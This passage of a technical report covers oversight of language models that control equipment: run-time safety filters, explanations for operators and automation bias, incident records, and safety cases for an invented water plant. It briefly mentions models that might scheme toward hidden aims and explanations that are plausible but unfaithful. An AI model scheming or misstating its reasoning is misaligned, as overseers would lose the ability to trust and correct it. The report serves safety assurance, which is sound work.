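| 4 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

At a distance of 12 metres, the filter reduces a command from the model of 8 m/s to 5 m/s, but passes a command of 3 m/s unchanged.

This version assumes that the vehicle can change its speed instantly. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 3 m/s every second. From 15 m/s, it needs 37.5 metres to stop. The table allows that speed 32 metres from the wall, so a vehicle that starts braking there would hit the wall at about 21 km/h.

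To correct this, the designer subtracts the braking distance from the margin:

*h* = *d* − 2 − *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *b* is the strongest braking available, 3 m/s². The rate of change is now d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*, where *a* is the acceleration, and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 10 m/s and 22 metres from the wall, the braking distance is 16.7 metres and the margin is 3.3 metres. The formula gives *a* ≤ −2.5 m/s², so the vehicle must already be braking fairly hard. When the margin reaches zero, the formula requires braking at 3 m/s², the brakes' limit. It never requires more if the vehicle starts with a positive margin. But if ice lowers the real limit to 1 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds.

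### Tests of safety filters on robot models

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put such a filter on the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. Sensors detect which parts of the workspace are occupied. Software then calculates a margin that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and any object it holds. On the real robot, the model plans 10 times a second and the filter corrects the motion 150 times a second, so the filter can respond to an obstacle that appears after the model has planned.

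The researchers compared their filter with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper. They ran each method 1,600 times in simulation on tabletop tasks with added obstacles. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Result | No filter | Gripper filter | Full-body filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collision | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| Task completed | 49.1 | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| Task completed with no collision | 18.3 | 54.4 | 52.1 |

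Both filters prevented most collisions and raised the completion rate, partly because a collision often ruins the task. The robot had a third as many collisions with the full-body filter as with the gripper filter, yet it completed about the same share of tasks safely with either. It completed the task despite a collision in 13.7 percent of runs with the gripper filter and 3.4 percent with the full-body filter. Giving up those completions is worth it when the robot works next to a person, but a robot that sorts soft toys might do better with the gripper filter.

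The average also hides a drop in the completion rate on tasks where the target object varied. With the full-body filter, that rate fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent, although the rate of completion without a collision rose from 20.8 to 38.2 percent. In some failed runs, the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

Collisions still occurred in 8.8 percent of runs, even though the simulated sensors were free of noise. Some happened because obstacles were never in view, and some because objects slipped in the gripper after the filter had estimated their position. The simulator itself caused other collisions. When the held object was not accounted for, the share of runs free of collisions fell from 91.2 to 76.7 percent.

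On a real robot arm, the filtered model put a banana in a bowl on a cluttered table without touching anything else. In a longer trial, it did so twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the arm's way. These trials show that the filter is fast enough for real sensors, but there are far too few of them to estimate a collision rate.

The real arm also shows how an unexplained model can become part of the safety filter. The robot has to touch the banana, so the filter must not treat it as an obstacle. An object detector, itself a neural network, finds the banana and the bowl, and the software removes them from the obstacle map. If the detector mistook a person's hand for the banana, the filter would stop protecting the hand. An approver therefore needs evidence about the detector as well as the barrier condition.

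*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which tested learned filters that accept a rule in ordinary language, also suggests that perception is the weakest part of the system. Filters that received the true positions of obstacles kept the robot safe and let it complete its tasks more reliably than filters that had only camera images. The camera-based filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task.

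### Allowing for measurement error with conformal prediction

A barrier function takes a distance as input, but a camera can only estimate that distance. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. Suppose an engineer compares 99 camera estimates with the true distances and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.4 metres, the next error will be at most 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 95 percent. The filter can then subtract 0.4 metres from each estimate. The engineer doesn't need to know how the camera software works or how the errors are distributed.

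The method assumes that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. The assumption is false if the engineer collected the 99 cases in clear weather and the vehicle now drives into fog. It is also false if all 99 images come from one short drive, since they resemble each other more than they resemble an image from the next street.

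The 95 percent applies to a single estimate, so at ten estimates a second, errors above 0.4 metres could occur once every two seconds on average. Collecting more cases allows a higher percentage. Du and Chan list conformal prediction among the main safety tools for language models in control loops, but it depends on a sample that resembles conditions in service, as does their bound on a supervising model's errors.

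### Where the strategy fails

A checker enforces only the rules it has been given. A filter that only prevents collisions will let a robot arm carry a full cup upside down, and a proof that a pump never runs dry doesn't show that the tank won't overflow. Engineers look for missing rules by listing the ways the equipment could cause harm. The list grows with the range of things the model can do, so it is short for a model that sets one temperature and much longer for one that controls a household robot.

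The guarantee does not cover hazards that the sensors miss. If a laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, the map marks the doorway as free space and the filter calculates a comfortable margin. Delay has a similar effect. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter updates its map of margins 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 5 centimetres between updates. They add that the arm may be unable to avoid a fast-moving obstacle without exceeding its speed limit.

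For some tasks nobody can write a complete definition of "safe". A filter can enforce "keep 30 centimetres from people" but not "hand the patient the cup without startling her". *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes work by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to rules that depend on what the objects are, such as not carrying water over a laptop. Someone still has to think of each rule, and software has to recognise the water and the laptop. Alternatively, the designer can enforce a substitute, such as a low speed limit near the patient, but must then acknowledge that the check covers only part of the requirement.

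A filter can also be too strict. Wilkinson and colleagues saw tasks fail when the robot needed a long detour but the filter held the arm back because the model's immediate goal was unsafe. If a factory robot makes 1,000 movements a day and the filter wrongly stops 1 percent of them, someone has to restart the robot ten times a day. Staff then have a reason to loosen the filter's limits or turn it off. One remedy is to tell the model which rule blocked its command and let it plan again a limited number of times.

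Rules can also conflict. If a vehicle has a wall ahead and a truck close behind, there may be no speed that keeps a safe distance from both. The designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, because the filter must send the motors a command even when no command satisfies every rule.

### Which needs for explanation the checks meet

Design-time checks help most with tracing behaviour to requirements. Each proved rule connects a requirement to the finished program, which an engineer can read even if a language model wrote it. But a model checker doesn't detect extra instructions that break no rule, so someone still has to look for code that no requirement calls for. With a run-time filter, the engineer can trace the requirement only to the filter, not to the model behind it.

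Checking also makes part of the system's behaviour predictable. As long as the assumptions hold, the vehicle stays 2 metres from the wall. The engineer still can't predict which of the permitted speeds the model will choose, or how often the filter will intervene.

An operator gets a reliable explanation of each correction, such as "reduced from 8 to 5 m/s because the wall is 12 metres away", because it states exactly what the filter calculated. It doesn't explain why the model output 8 m/s. Similarly, a limit on set points doesn't show whether the model has accounted for a pump under repair.

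After an accident, investigators can use the filter's records to see which rules were satisfied and which readings the filter used. If every rule was satisfied and someone was still hurt, they can concentrate on missing rules, faulty sensors and wrong assumptions. They may also find that the model had been outputting dangerous speeds for weeks while the filter corrected them. To find out why, they have to test or examine the model itself.

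## Explanations for operators and for accident investigators

Operators and accident investigators both need to know why a model in service produced an output. An operator has to judge a single recommendation before acting on it, often within minutes, while an investigator may have months but depends on what the system recorded at the time.

### What an operator's message should contain

Suppose the chlorine level at the outlet of a water treatment plant falls below its alarm limit, and a language model recommends a higher dose. The table compares two messages the operator might see.

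| What the operator needs | Useful message | Useless message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed action | "Raise chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.2 mg/L." | "Optimise chlorine dosing." |
| The readings behind it | "Outlet chlorine 0.42 mg/L at 14:06, down from 0.71 at 13:40. Alarm limit 0.50. No reading from second analyser since 13:52." | "Based on a comprehensive analysis of plant conditions." |
| What would change it | "If a hand sample reads above 0.50, suspect the analyser and keep the present dose." | "Conditions may vary." |
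| How to reject it | "Press Reject to keep 1.8. At the present rate, chlorine reaches the 0.30 minimum at about 14:17." | "Please confirm to ensure safe water." |

Both messages may recommend the right action, but only the useful one helps the operator notice a faulty analyser. The operator can read it in about 20 seconds, which leaves about ten minutes to take a hand sample.

Conventional software should fill in the readings, the deadline and the effect of rejecting the advice, because a model's own account of what mattered may be plausible but unfaithful. Software can also test the line about what would change the recommendation by rerunning the model with the outlet reading set to 0.55. If the model still recommends a higher dose, the low reading probably did not lead to the recommendation, and the message should not present it as the reason.

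Clinicians who work under time pressure want similar information. In a survey for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 17 of 19 surgeons and emergency physicians wanted to see the recommended treatment, and 15 wanted to see the patient data the system had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. Model performance matters more to the person who approves the system than to a clinician treating a bleeding patient.

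Showing what a system took into account can help experts spot its mistakes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched automated agents run a simulated sector on a display that marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers saw that one agent treated a slower aircraft as a risk, although the aircraft behind was gaining on it by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They concluded that the agent was too cautious. The sessions did not measure how often controllers would catch such mistakes during normal work.

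The readings should be on the screen, not behind a link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which links to evidence reduced overreliance, even though few people inspected the evidence. The option to reject also has to be easy to use. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that building managers need manual overrides and clear safety limits, and that an operator who distrusts a system will turn it off.

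### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads trained professionals too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the advice on three of those cases contained deliberate errors. The errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. About 70 percent chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

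Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

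Adding an explanation to the advice has had mixed results. The most favourable come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They answered 72.5 percent correctly with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent when they saw only the AI's answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. But they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases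 when it wrote out its steps and 75 percent when it did not.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People accepted more wrong answers when the explanation argued only for the answer, and fewer when it gave arguments for and against. With 25 people in each group, however, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that decrease about three times in ten.

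The study least favourable to explanations used the task closest to monitoring equipment. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with AI experience to check an AI's verdicts on 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was wrong on six. One group saw only the verdicts, one also had a dashboard of evidence, and one could question a language model about the same evidence. Average accuracy was 62 percent with verdicts alone, 74 percent with the dashboard and 71 percent with the chat. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 percent, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by making people agree with an AI that was usually right.

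The table shows how often people rejected wrong advice. It also includes *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data.

| Study | Explanation | Rejected without it (%) | Rejected with it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Language model's reasons | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 45.8 | 53.1 |
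| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Reasons in plain language | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer only | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues | Dashboard | 57 | 29 |
| Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues | Chat | 57 | 11 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five possible diagnoses | 69.4 | 20.0 |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. In the drone study, for example, the percentage covers only cases where the person's first judgement was right and the AI's was wrong.

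The results may differ because some explanations were easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, while the people in the study by Palod and colleagues couldn't verify the answers. The chat turned readings into fluent prose, which may have given people less reason to look at the readings themselves. But the radiologists had both the images and the expertise, and step-by-step reasoning still didn't help them catch errors. Showing operators readings they can check is therefore a sensible precaution, but it hasn't been proven to work.

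Asking people to decide before they see the advice isn't reliable protection either. The drone participants decided first and then abandoned most of their correct judgements. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 trauma clinicians did better. In 71 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared while clinicians were still deciding, and they switched to the wrong answer in only two.

Operators may not learn to distrust an unreliable assistant just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that had been wrong in the last four trials was as persuasive as one that had been right. Its influence fell to about the level of chance only when people were very confident in their own answer and received feedback that the assistant kept being wrong. A plant should therefore tell operators when a recommendation they accepted turns out to be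 wrong.

### Missed errors in a shift

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations a shift and 1 percent of them, or two, are wrong. If operators catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, they miss 0.4 per shift on average. If a fluent explanation lowers detection to 50 percent, they miss one per shift. With three shifts a day, missed errors rise from 36 to 90 in a 30-day month.

Explanations can also keep operators from rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. At this plant, the same increase would mean about nine more correct recommendations accepted per shift. Participants also rejected less of the incorrect advice, though the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A drop of that size here would mean one more incorrect recommendation accepted about every 22 shifts. This could be a good trade-off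 if a mistake leaves an office cold, but a bad one if it sends untreated water to a town.

In the experiments that report how often the advice was wrong, it was wrong at least a fifth of the time. If only 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, an operator may approve a hundred sound ones before seeing a bad one, and may check less carefully as a result. The plant can measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations by mixing some into simulator sessions at a realistic rate. To distinguish a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 50 percent, it needs about 40 wrong recommendations with the explanation and 40 without. At two per shift, that takes 40 simulated shifts.

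### Alarm load and loss of manual skill

Explanations take up the operator's time. Reading 200 of them in a shift, at 20 seconds each, takes 67 minutes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations made people slower to respond, while reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a control-room task. In the study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system, which the paper does not describe as a language model. The system detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened recovery procedure. In two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen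 procedures but no AI.

The third fault set off a flood of alarms as a reactor began to overheat, and the AI made almost no difference in that case. Filtering out less important alarms reduced errors during the flood, although people with the filter adjusted the cooling less accurately. This suggests that a plant should reduce the number of alarms before adding explanations to them. It could also group related alarms so that the operator reads one message about a failed pump instead of ten about its effects. CISA warns that false alarms from the AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

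CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In one simulated fault, automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow manually. People with the AI opened fewer procedures during this fault, which saves time while the AI works but gives them less practice in finding the right procedure when it doesn't. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. Neither source measures how quickly skills fade, so a plant should schedule regular practice without the AI and compare recovery times across sessions.

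### When events move faster than people can read

A person's approval protects the plant only if that person has time to notice the message, read it, check it and act. In the earlier tank example, the level rises by 0.5 percentage points a second and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. If a message appears when the tank is 90 percent full, the valve has to start closing within 10 seconds to prevent an overflow. An operator who needs 20 seconds to read the message will be too late.

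Trauma clinicians had a similar problem. In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, they had finished the case before the AI's recommendation appeared. Recommendations still improved their accuracy overall, with odds of a correct decision 1.8 times as high as without AI.

CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of automated cars in Texas that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified in 2026. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The monitors did not prevent these crashes, though they may have prevented others, which this count would not include.

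Designers should time the whole response in a simulator, using the slowest operators as well as the average ones. If the response takes longer than the hazard allows, a safety filter or an automatic shutdown has to provide the protection. The operator can still use an explanation afterwards to decide whether to restart.

### What to record for an investigation

Investigators can reconstruct a decision only if the system saved the details when it was made.

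| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version of the model, its prompt and the software that runs it | Which other vehicles or plants may have the same fault |
| Inputs as the model received them, with times | Whether the hazard was in the data |
| Sampling settings: temperature, random seed and any starting noise | How far chance could have affected the output |
| Stated reasoning and unaltered output | What the model wrote, and whether the action matched it |
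| Each filter decision and the rule behind it | Whether the filter passed, changed or blocked the command |
| Final command and the equipment's response | Whether the equipment did what it was told |
| What the operator saw and did, with times | Whether anyone had a real chance to intervene |

The inputs must be the ones the model actually received. Software often shrinks camera images before passing them to the model, and a pedestrian who is obvious in the original may be a few blurred pixels in the smaller copy.

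All the clocks also have to agree. An error of half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres, could make it look as if the car braked before the pedestrian appeared.

Approval times also show whether operators really checked what they approved. An operator who took two seconds to approve a message that takes 20 seconds to read probably didn't read it. Amazu and colleagues note that plants already log manual interventions but rarely analyse them.

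A plant can easily keep complete records of 200 recommendations a shift. A driving model that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, and storing every camera image is expensive, so the designer may keep images only from the minutes around a crash or hard braking. The much smaller records of versions, settings, text and commands should cover the whole trip, because the cause may come before those minutes.

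### Why a replay may not match

An investigator who feeds the recorded inputs back into the model may get a different output. Reusing the original random seed doesn't remove rounding differences, and the supplier may have replaced the model since the accident. In a vehicle, a small difference in one movement changes the next camera image, so the replay can drift further from the original with every step.

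The investigator should therefore run the replay many times. If a dangerous command appears in 20 of 1,000 runs, its probability under those conditions is roughly 1 to 3 percent, and the operator of a large fleet should expect it again. If it never appears, its probability is probably below 0.3 percent, as long as the replay conditions match the original ones. The log could still be right in that case, because the command may have been rare or the conditions may have differed. If the system records the probabilities of the leading tokens as it generates each command, the investigator can see directly whether the command was nearly tied with an alternative or was the clear first choice.

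Replays can also help find a cause. The investigator can change one input, such as a reading from a suspect sensor, and run another 1,000 replays. If the dangerous command becomes much rarer, that reading contributed to it, regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

### What a record can establish without an explanation

Investigators can learn a lot about a crash without explaining a model, as a case in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows. A Tesla left the road at more than 70 miles an hour, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

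To reach that finding, investigators had to know the pedal's position and who was in control, but not how the software chooses its movements. The finding contradicted the driver's account. Investigators should treat a model's stated reasoning like a witness statement, keeping it and checking it against the other records.

If nobody had touched the pedal, the same facts would have shown that the software was driving, but not why it accelerated. Investigators would then have needed the camera images and the exact software version to run tests with changed inputs.

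A regulator can sometimes act before anyone knows the internal cause. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles. According to The Machine Record, software before version RC-01-05 could change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The recall identifies the dangerous behaviour and the affected versions, which is enough to decide which cars need the update. To check whether the new version has fixed the fault or only made it rarer, engineers can rerun the recorded situations on it and then watch the updated cars in traffic.

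## Assembling the evidence before a model is given device control

An approver has to decide whether a model may control equipment before there are any events to investigate. A safety case brings the evidence for that decision together in one argument. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety cases spread to oil platforms, railways and high-rise housing after major accidents in each. Under this approach the regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show that its system meets it.

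### Methods for systems with learned components

The University of York's AMLAS method divides the work on a learned component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers write part of the safety argument and collect evidence for it.

Habli and colleagues describe a learned system for intensive care that recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. In 35 percent of cases it recommended a sudden large change in dose, which can harm the patient. Clinicians had made such changes in 3 percent of the same cases. The researchers turned the hazard into a training requirement by penalising large changes, and the retrained system recommended them in 8 percent of cases.

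A water plant owner who buys a finished language model can't do this, because only the supplier controls the data and training. York's later BIG argument therefore adds a separate part for general-purpose models and connects it to arguments about the whole system and its effects on people.

UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, but leaves the design to the manufacturer. The standard was not written for plants with operators on shift, but two of its ideas are useful there. One is to add up the risk from all hazards instead of accepting each hazard separately, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says the standard highly recommends. The other is to keep checking the safety case against data collected in service.

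*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model that follows a passenger's instructions. The case covers nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and applies only in the CARLA simulator. A hazard analysis normally lists only what can go wrong, but this one also lists safe instructions and their expected results, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. The case therefore has to show that SimLingo both rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.

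### Intended use and limits

An invented water treatment plant supplies a small town. Water passes through a 300-cubic-metre tank, where chlorine kills germs. A conventional controller runs the dosing pump to hold the chlorine at a target concentration. Every five minutes, a language model reads the measurements, operators' notes, laboratory results and weather warnings, and proposes a new target. A safety filter checks the proposal before it reaches the controller. A separate shut-off closes the outlet if chlorine falls below 0.3 mg/L or rises above 3 mg/L.

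The safety case starts with what the model may do. The model may propose targets between 0.3 and 1.5 mg/L while the flow is between 300 and 900 cubic metres an hour. It can't change the pump speed, the filter or the shut-off. The approval doesn't apply when staff have partly drained the tank for cleaning, because the water then passes through it faster.

The owner also has to justify using a language model at all. CISA advises owners to first consider whether an established technology meets their needs. In this plant, a short formula could set the target from the flow. The model is worth its risks only if it does something useful that the formula can't, such as raising the chlorine when an operator writes that the river is turning muddy.

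### Hazards

Chlorine needs time to work, so in this plant its concentration in mg/L multiplied by the minutes the water spends in the tank must be at least 15. At 600 cubic metres an hour, the water spends 30 minutes in the tank, so the target must be at least 0.5 mg/L. At 900 cubic metres an hour, it spends 20 minutes, so the minimum rises to 0.75 mg/L. The filter calculates this minimum from the flow meter's reading.

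Engineers can search for hazards by asking what happens if an output is too low, too high, late or missing. If the chlorine target is too low, the town receives poorly disinfected water, and if it is too high, the water contains too much chlorine. A late target may suit the flow ten minutes ago rather than the current flow. If the connection to the model fails, no target arrives.

The notes can also create hazards. An operator might write "complaints about taste, go easy on the chlorine", and the model might lower the target too far. As in the SimLingo case, the owner has to test both requests the model should follow and requests it should refuse, because a model that ignored every note would be no better than the formula.

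A sudden drop in the chlorine target resembles the sudden dose changes in intensive care. The owner can't retrain the model, so the filter prevents such drops by limiting each reduction to 0.1 mg/L. Increases have no such limit below 1.5 mg/L, because a delay in raising the chlorine could be dangerous.

### Claims

The owner's main claim is that, within the stated limits, fewer than 10 unsafe targets per million hours reach the controller. This is the same rate as the SIL 1 limit, which the owner borrows as a yardstick even though the model is not a safety function. Five smaller claims support it:

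1. The controller keeps the chlorine close to any permitted target.
2. At most 1 in 1,000 of the model's proposals is unsafe.
3. The filter passes at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals when its measurements are correct.
4. Faults that both cause an unsafe proposal and blind the filter are rare enough to keep the total below 10.
5. If no valid proposal arrives for ten minutes, the controller returns to a fixed target of 1.0 mg/L, which is safe at every permitted flow.

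### The failure budget

The model makes 12 proposals an hour. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe and the filter passes 1 in 10,000 of those, unsafe targets reach the controller at a rate of

12 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000012 per hour

That is 1.2 per million hours, or one about every 95 years.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the model and the filter fail independently. A single fault can make both fail, which engineers call a common cause failure. Suppose the flow meter sticks at 600 cubic metres an hour while the real flow rises to 900. The model reads 600 and proposes 0.6 mg/L. The filter also reads 600, calculates a minimum of 0.5 and passes the proposal, although the water now needs 0.75. The shut-off doesn't react, because the chlorine stays above 0.3.

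If a fraction *c* of unsafe proposals comes from such a fault, the rate becomes

*np*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

Here *n* is the number of proposals per hour, *p* is the share that is unsafe, and *m* is the share of the other unsafe proposals that the filter misses. With *c* at 1 percent, 120 of the 12,000 unsafe proposals in a million hours come from the faulty meter, and the filter passes all of them. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

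| Situation | Unsafe targets per million hours |
| --- | --- |
| Model and filter fail independently | 1.2 |
| 1% of unsafe proposals come from a fault that blinds the filter | 121 |
| Same, with a filter that misses ten times fewer of the others | 120 |
| Same, with a model that makes ten times fewer mistakes of its own | 120 |
| Same, with a second flow meter that exposes 99 in 100 of the shared faults | 2.4 |

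Adding a second flow meter cuts the total by a factor of 50, while making either the model or the filter ten times better hardly changes it. A supplier's offer of a more accurate model would therefore help this plant much less than a second meter would.

These figures count unsafe targets, and a single fault can produce many of them. A meter that sticks for a whole day produces 288 in a row. An average of 121 per million hours could therefore mean one bad five-minute period every eleven months or one bad day about every 270 years. The town would probably cope much better with the bad five minutes than with the bad day, so the safety case should also include how long a fault could last before somebody finds it.

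The owner can't establish independence by counting failures. To keep the total below 10, no more than about 1 in 1,400 unsafe proposals can come from a shared fault. The model makes about 105 unsafe proposals a year, so the owner would need about 39 years without one from a shared fault to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low.

Engineers have to make the two meters independent by design instead. The second meter should work on a different principle and have its own cable and power supply, and only the filter should receive its reading. Even then, both meters can be wrong at once if a technician calibrates them against the same faulty reference.

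### Evidence for each claim

The table compares the main types of evidence as they apply to this plant.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated reasoning | Which notes and readings the model cited, for operators and investigators to check | That a cited reading caused the proposal, unless intervention tests confirm it |
| Internal analysis | That this version uses a particular reading, or has a particular fault | That it has no other faults |
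| Formal proof | That the filter's program never passes a target below its calculated minimum | That the flow reading is right, or that 15 is the right requirement |
| Testing | That at most 1 in 1,000 proposals is unsafe in conditions like those tested | What the model does in conditions the tests left out |
| Field records | That the whole system copes with real weather, staff and faults | How often rare failures occur, or how a changed system will behave |

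Engineers can support claims 1 and 5 by analysing the conventional controller and testing it on the real equipment. Claim 2 depends on testing the model. Claim 3 needs both a proof of the filter's program and tests of the computer it runs on. Claim 4 needs a design review and tests with deliberately introduced faults.

None of the five claims relies on the model's stated reasoning. *Safety Cases* (2024) gave such reasoning more weight, ranking reasoning written out in text among the three best of sixteen arguments that developers of advanced AI might use, alongside monitoring and testbeds. That ranking concerned very capable AI systems in general. The tests on driving models are more relevant to device control, and Yu and colleagues found a third of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations unreliable. The owner should keep the water model's explanations as a record but not use them to reduce the failure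 estimate.

Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example that places test evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. If the water plant's model passes 3,000 tests, the owner still has to explain why those cases resemble the storms, sensor faults and notes that the plant will meet in service.

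### Doubts and their answers

In the Assurance 2.0 method, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. The team records each defeater, then either answers it, changes the system, or openly accepts the remaining risk.

One defeater for the water plant is that some water takes a shorter path through the tank, while the filter's formula assumes that all of it stays there equally long. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is untrue but close enough for the decision, and recommends listing such simplifications and checking each one. Suppose a dye test shows that the fastest water leaves after 80 percent of the average time. The minimum target then rises from 0.5 to 0.63 mg/L at the middle flow and from 0.75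 to 0.94 mg/L at the highest. The simplification is therefore not close enough, so the engineers have to correct the filter.

The simulator may also not behave like the plant. The scope of UL 4600, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes inaccurate simulation models and biased test data. The team can run the simulator on past storms and compare the predicted chlorine levels with the recorded ones. If it predicts 0.8 mg/L where the plant measured 0.6, it makes the model's targets look safer than they are.

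Some questions about the model can't be answered, such as why it proposes 0.72 mg/L on a given morning and not 0.70. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the approver keep a list of everything they do not understand and ask whether the decision depends on each item. The choice between 0.72 and 0.70 can stay unexplained, since both are safe and the filter would work the same way without an explanation. The decision does depend on the number 15 in the filter's formula, so an approver who doesn't know where it came from can either find out, rely on a named expert with a recorded reason, or withhold approval.

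### What the supplier does not disclose

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of its own. Barrett's team hoped to use this as part of RobotCorp's safety case, but could not resolve serious doubts about its relevance. They concluded that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, and that developers do not currently provide them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had urged developers to produce and share them two years earlier.

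Even a thorough case from the supplier might not show that a model is safe where it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish the safety of a model in general, such as whether it explains how to make bombs, from the safety of a system in its place of use. A model that refuses every dangerous request on the supplier's list can still set the chlorine too low in wet weather.

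An assessor who can't access the model's weights can't examine its internal computation. If the supplier also keeps the training secret, the assessor can't check whether the training data included the test cases or close copies of them, which may make the model do better on the tests than it will in service. The assessor also can't tell what the supplier changed between two versions, or which old test results might therefore still apply.

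Certification does not necessarily fill these gaps. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, says its AI certification currently consists entirely of document review, without physical testing. UL 4600 does not require developers to reveal technical details to outsiders, according to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard.

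The owner can write new test cases that have never been online, and can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Alternatively, the owner could run a model with published weights on the plant's own computers. The owner would control the version and could give an assessor full access to the model. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but choosing a chlorine target from a few readings and notes is a modest task. The new test cases would still be necessary, because published weights do not reveal the training data.

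### Staged release

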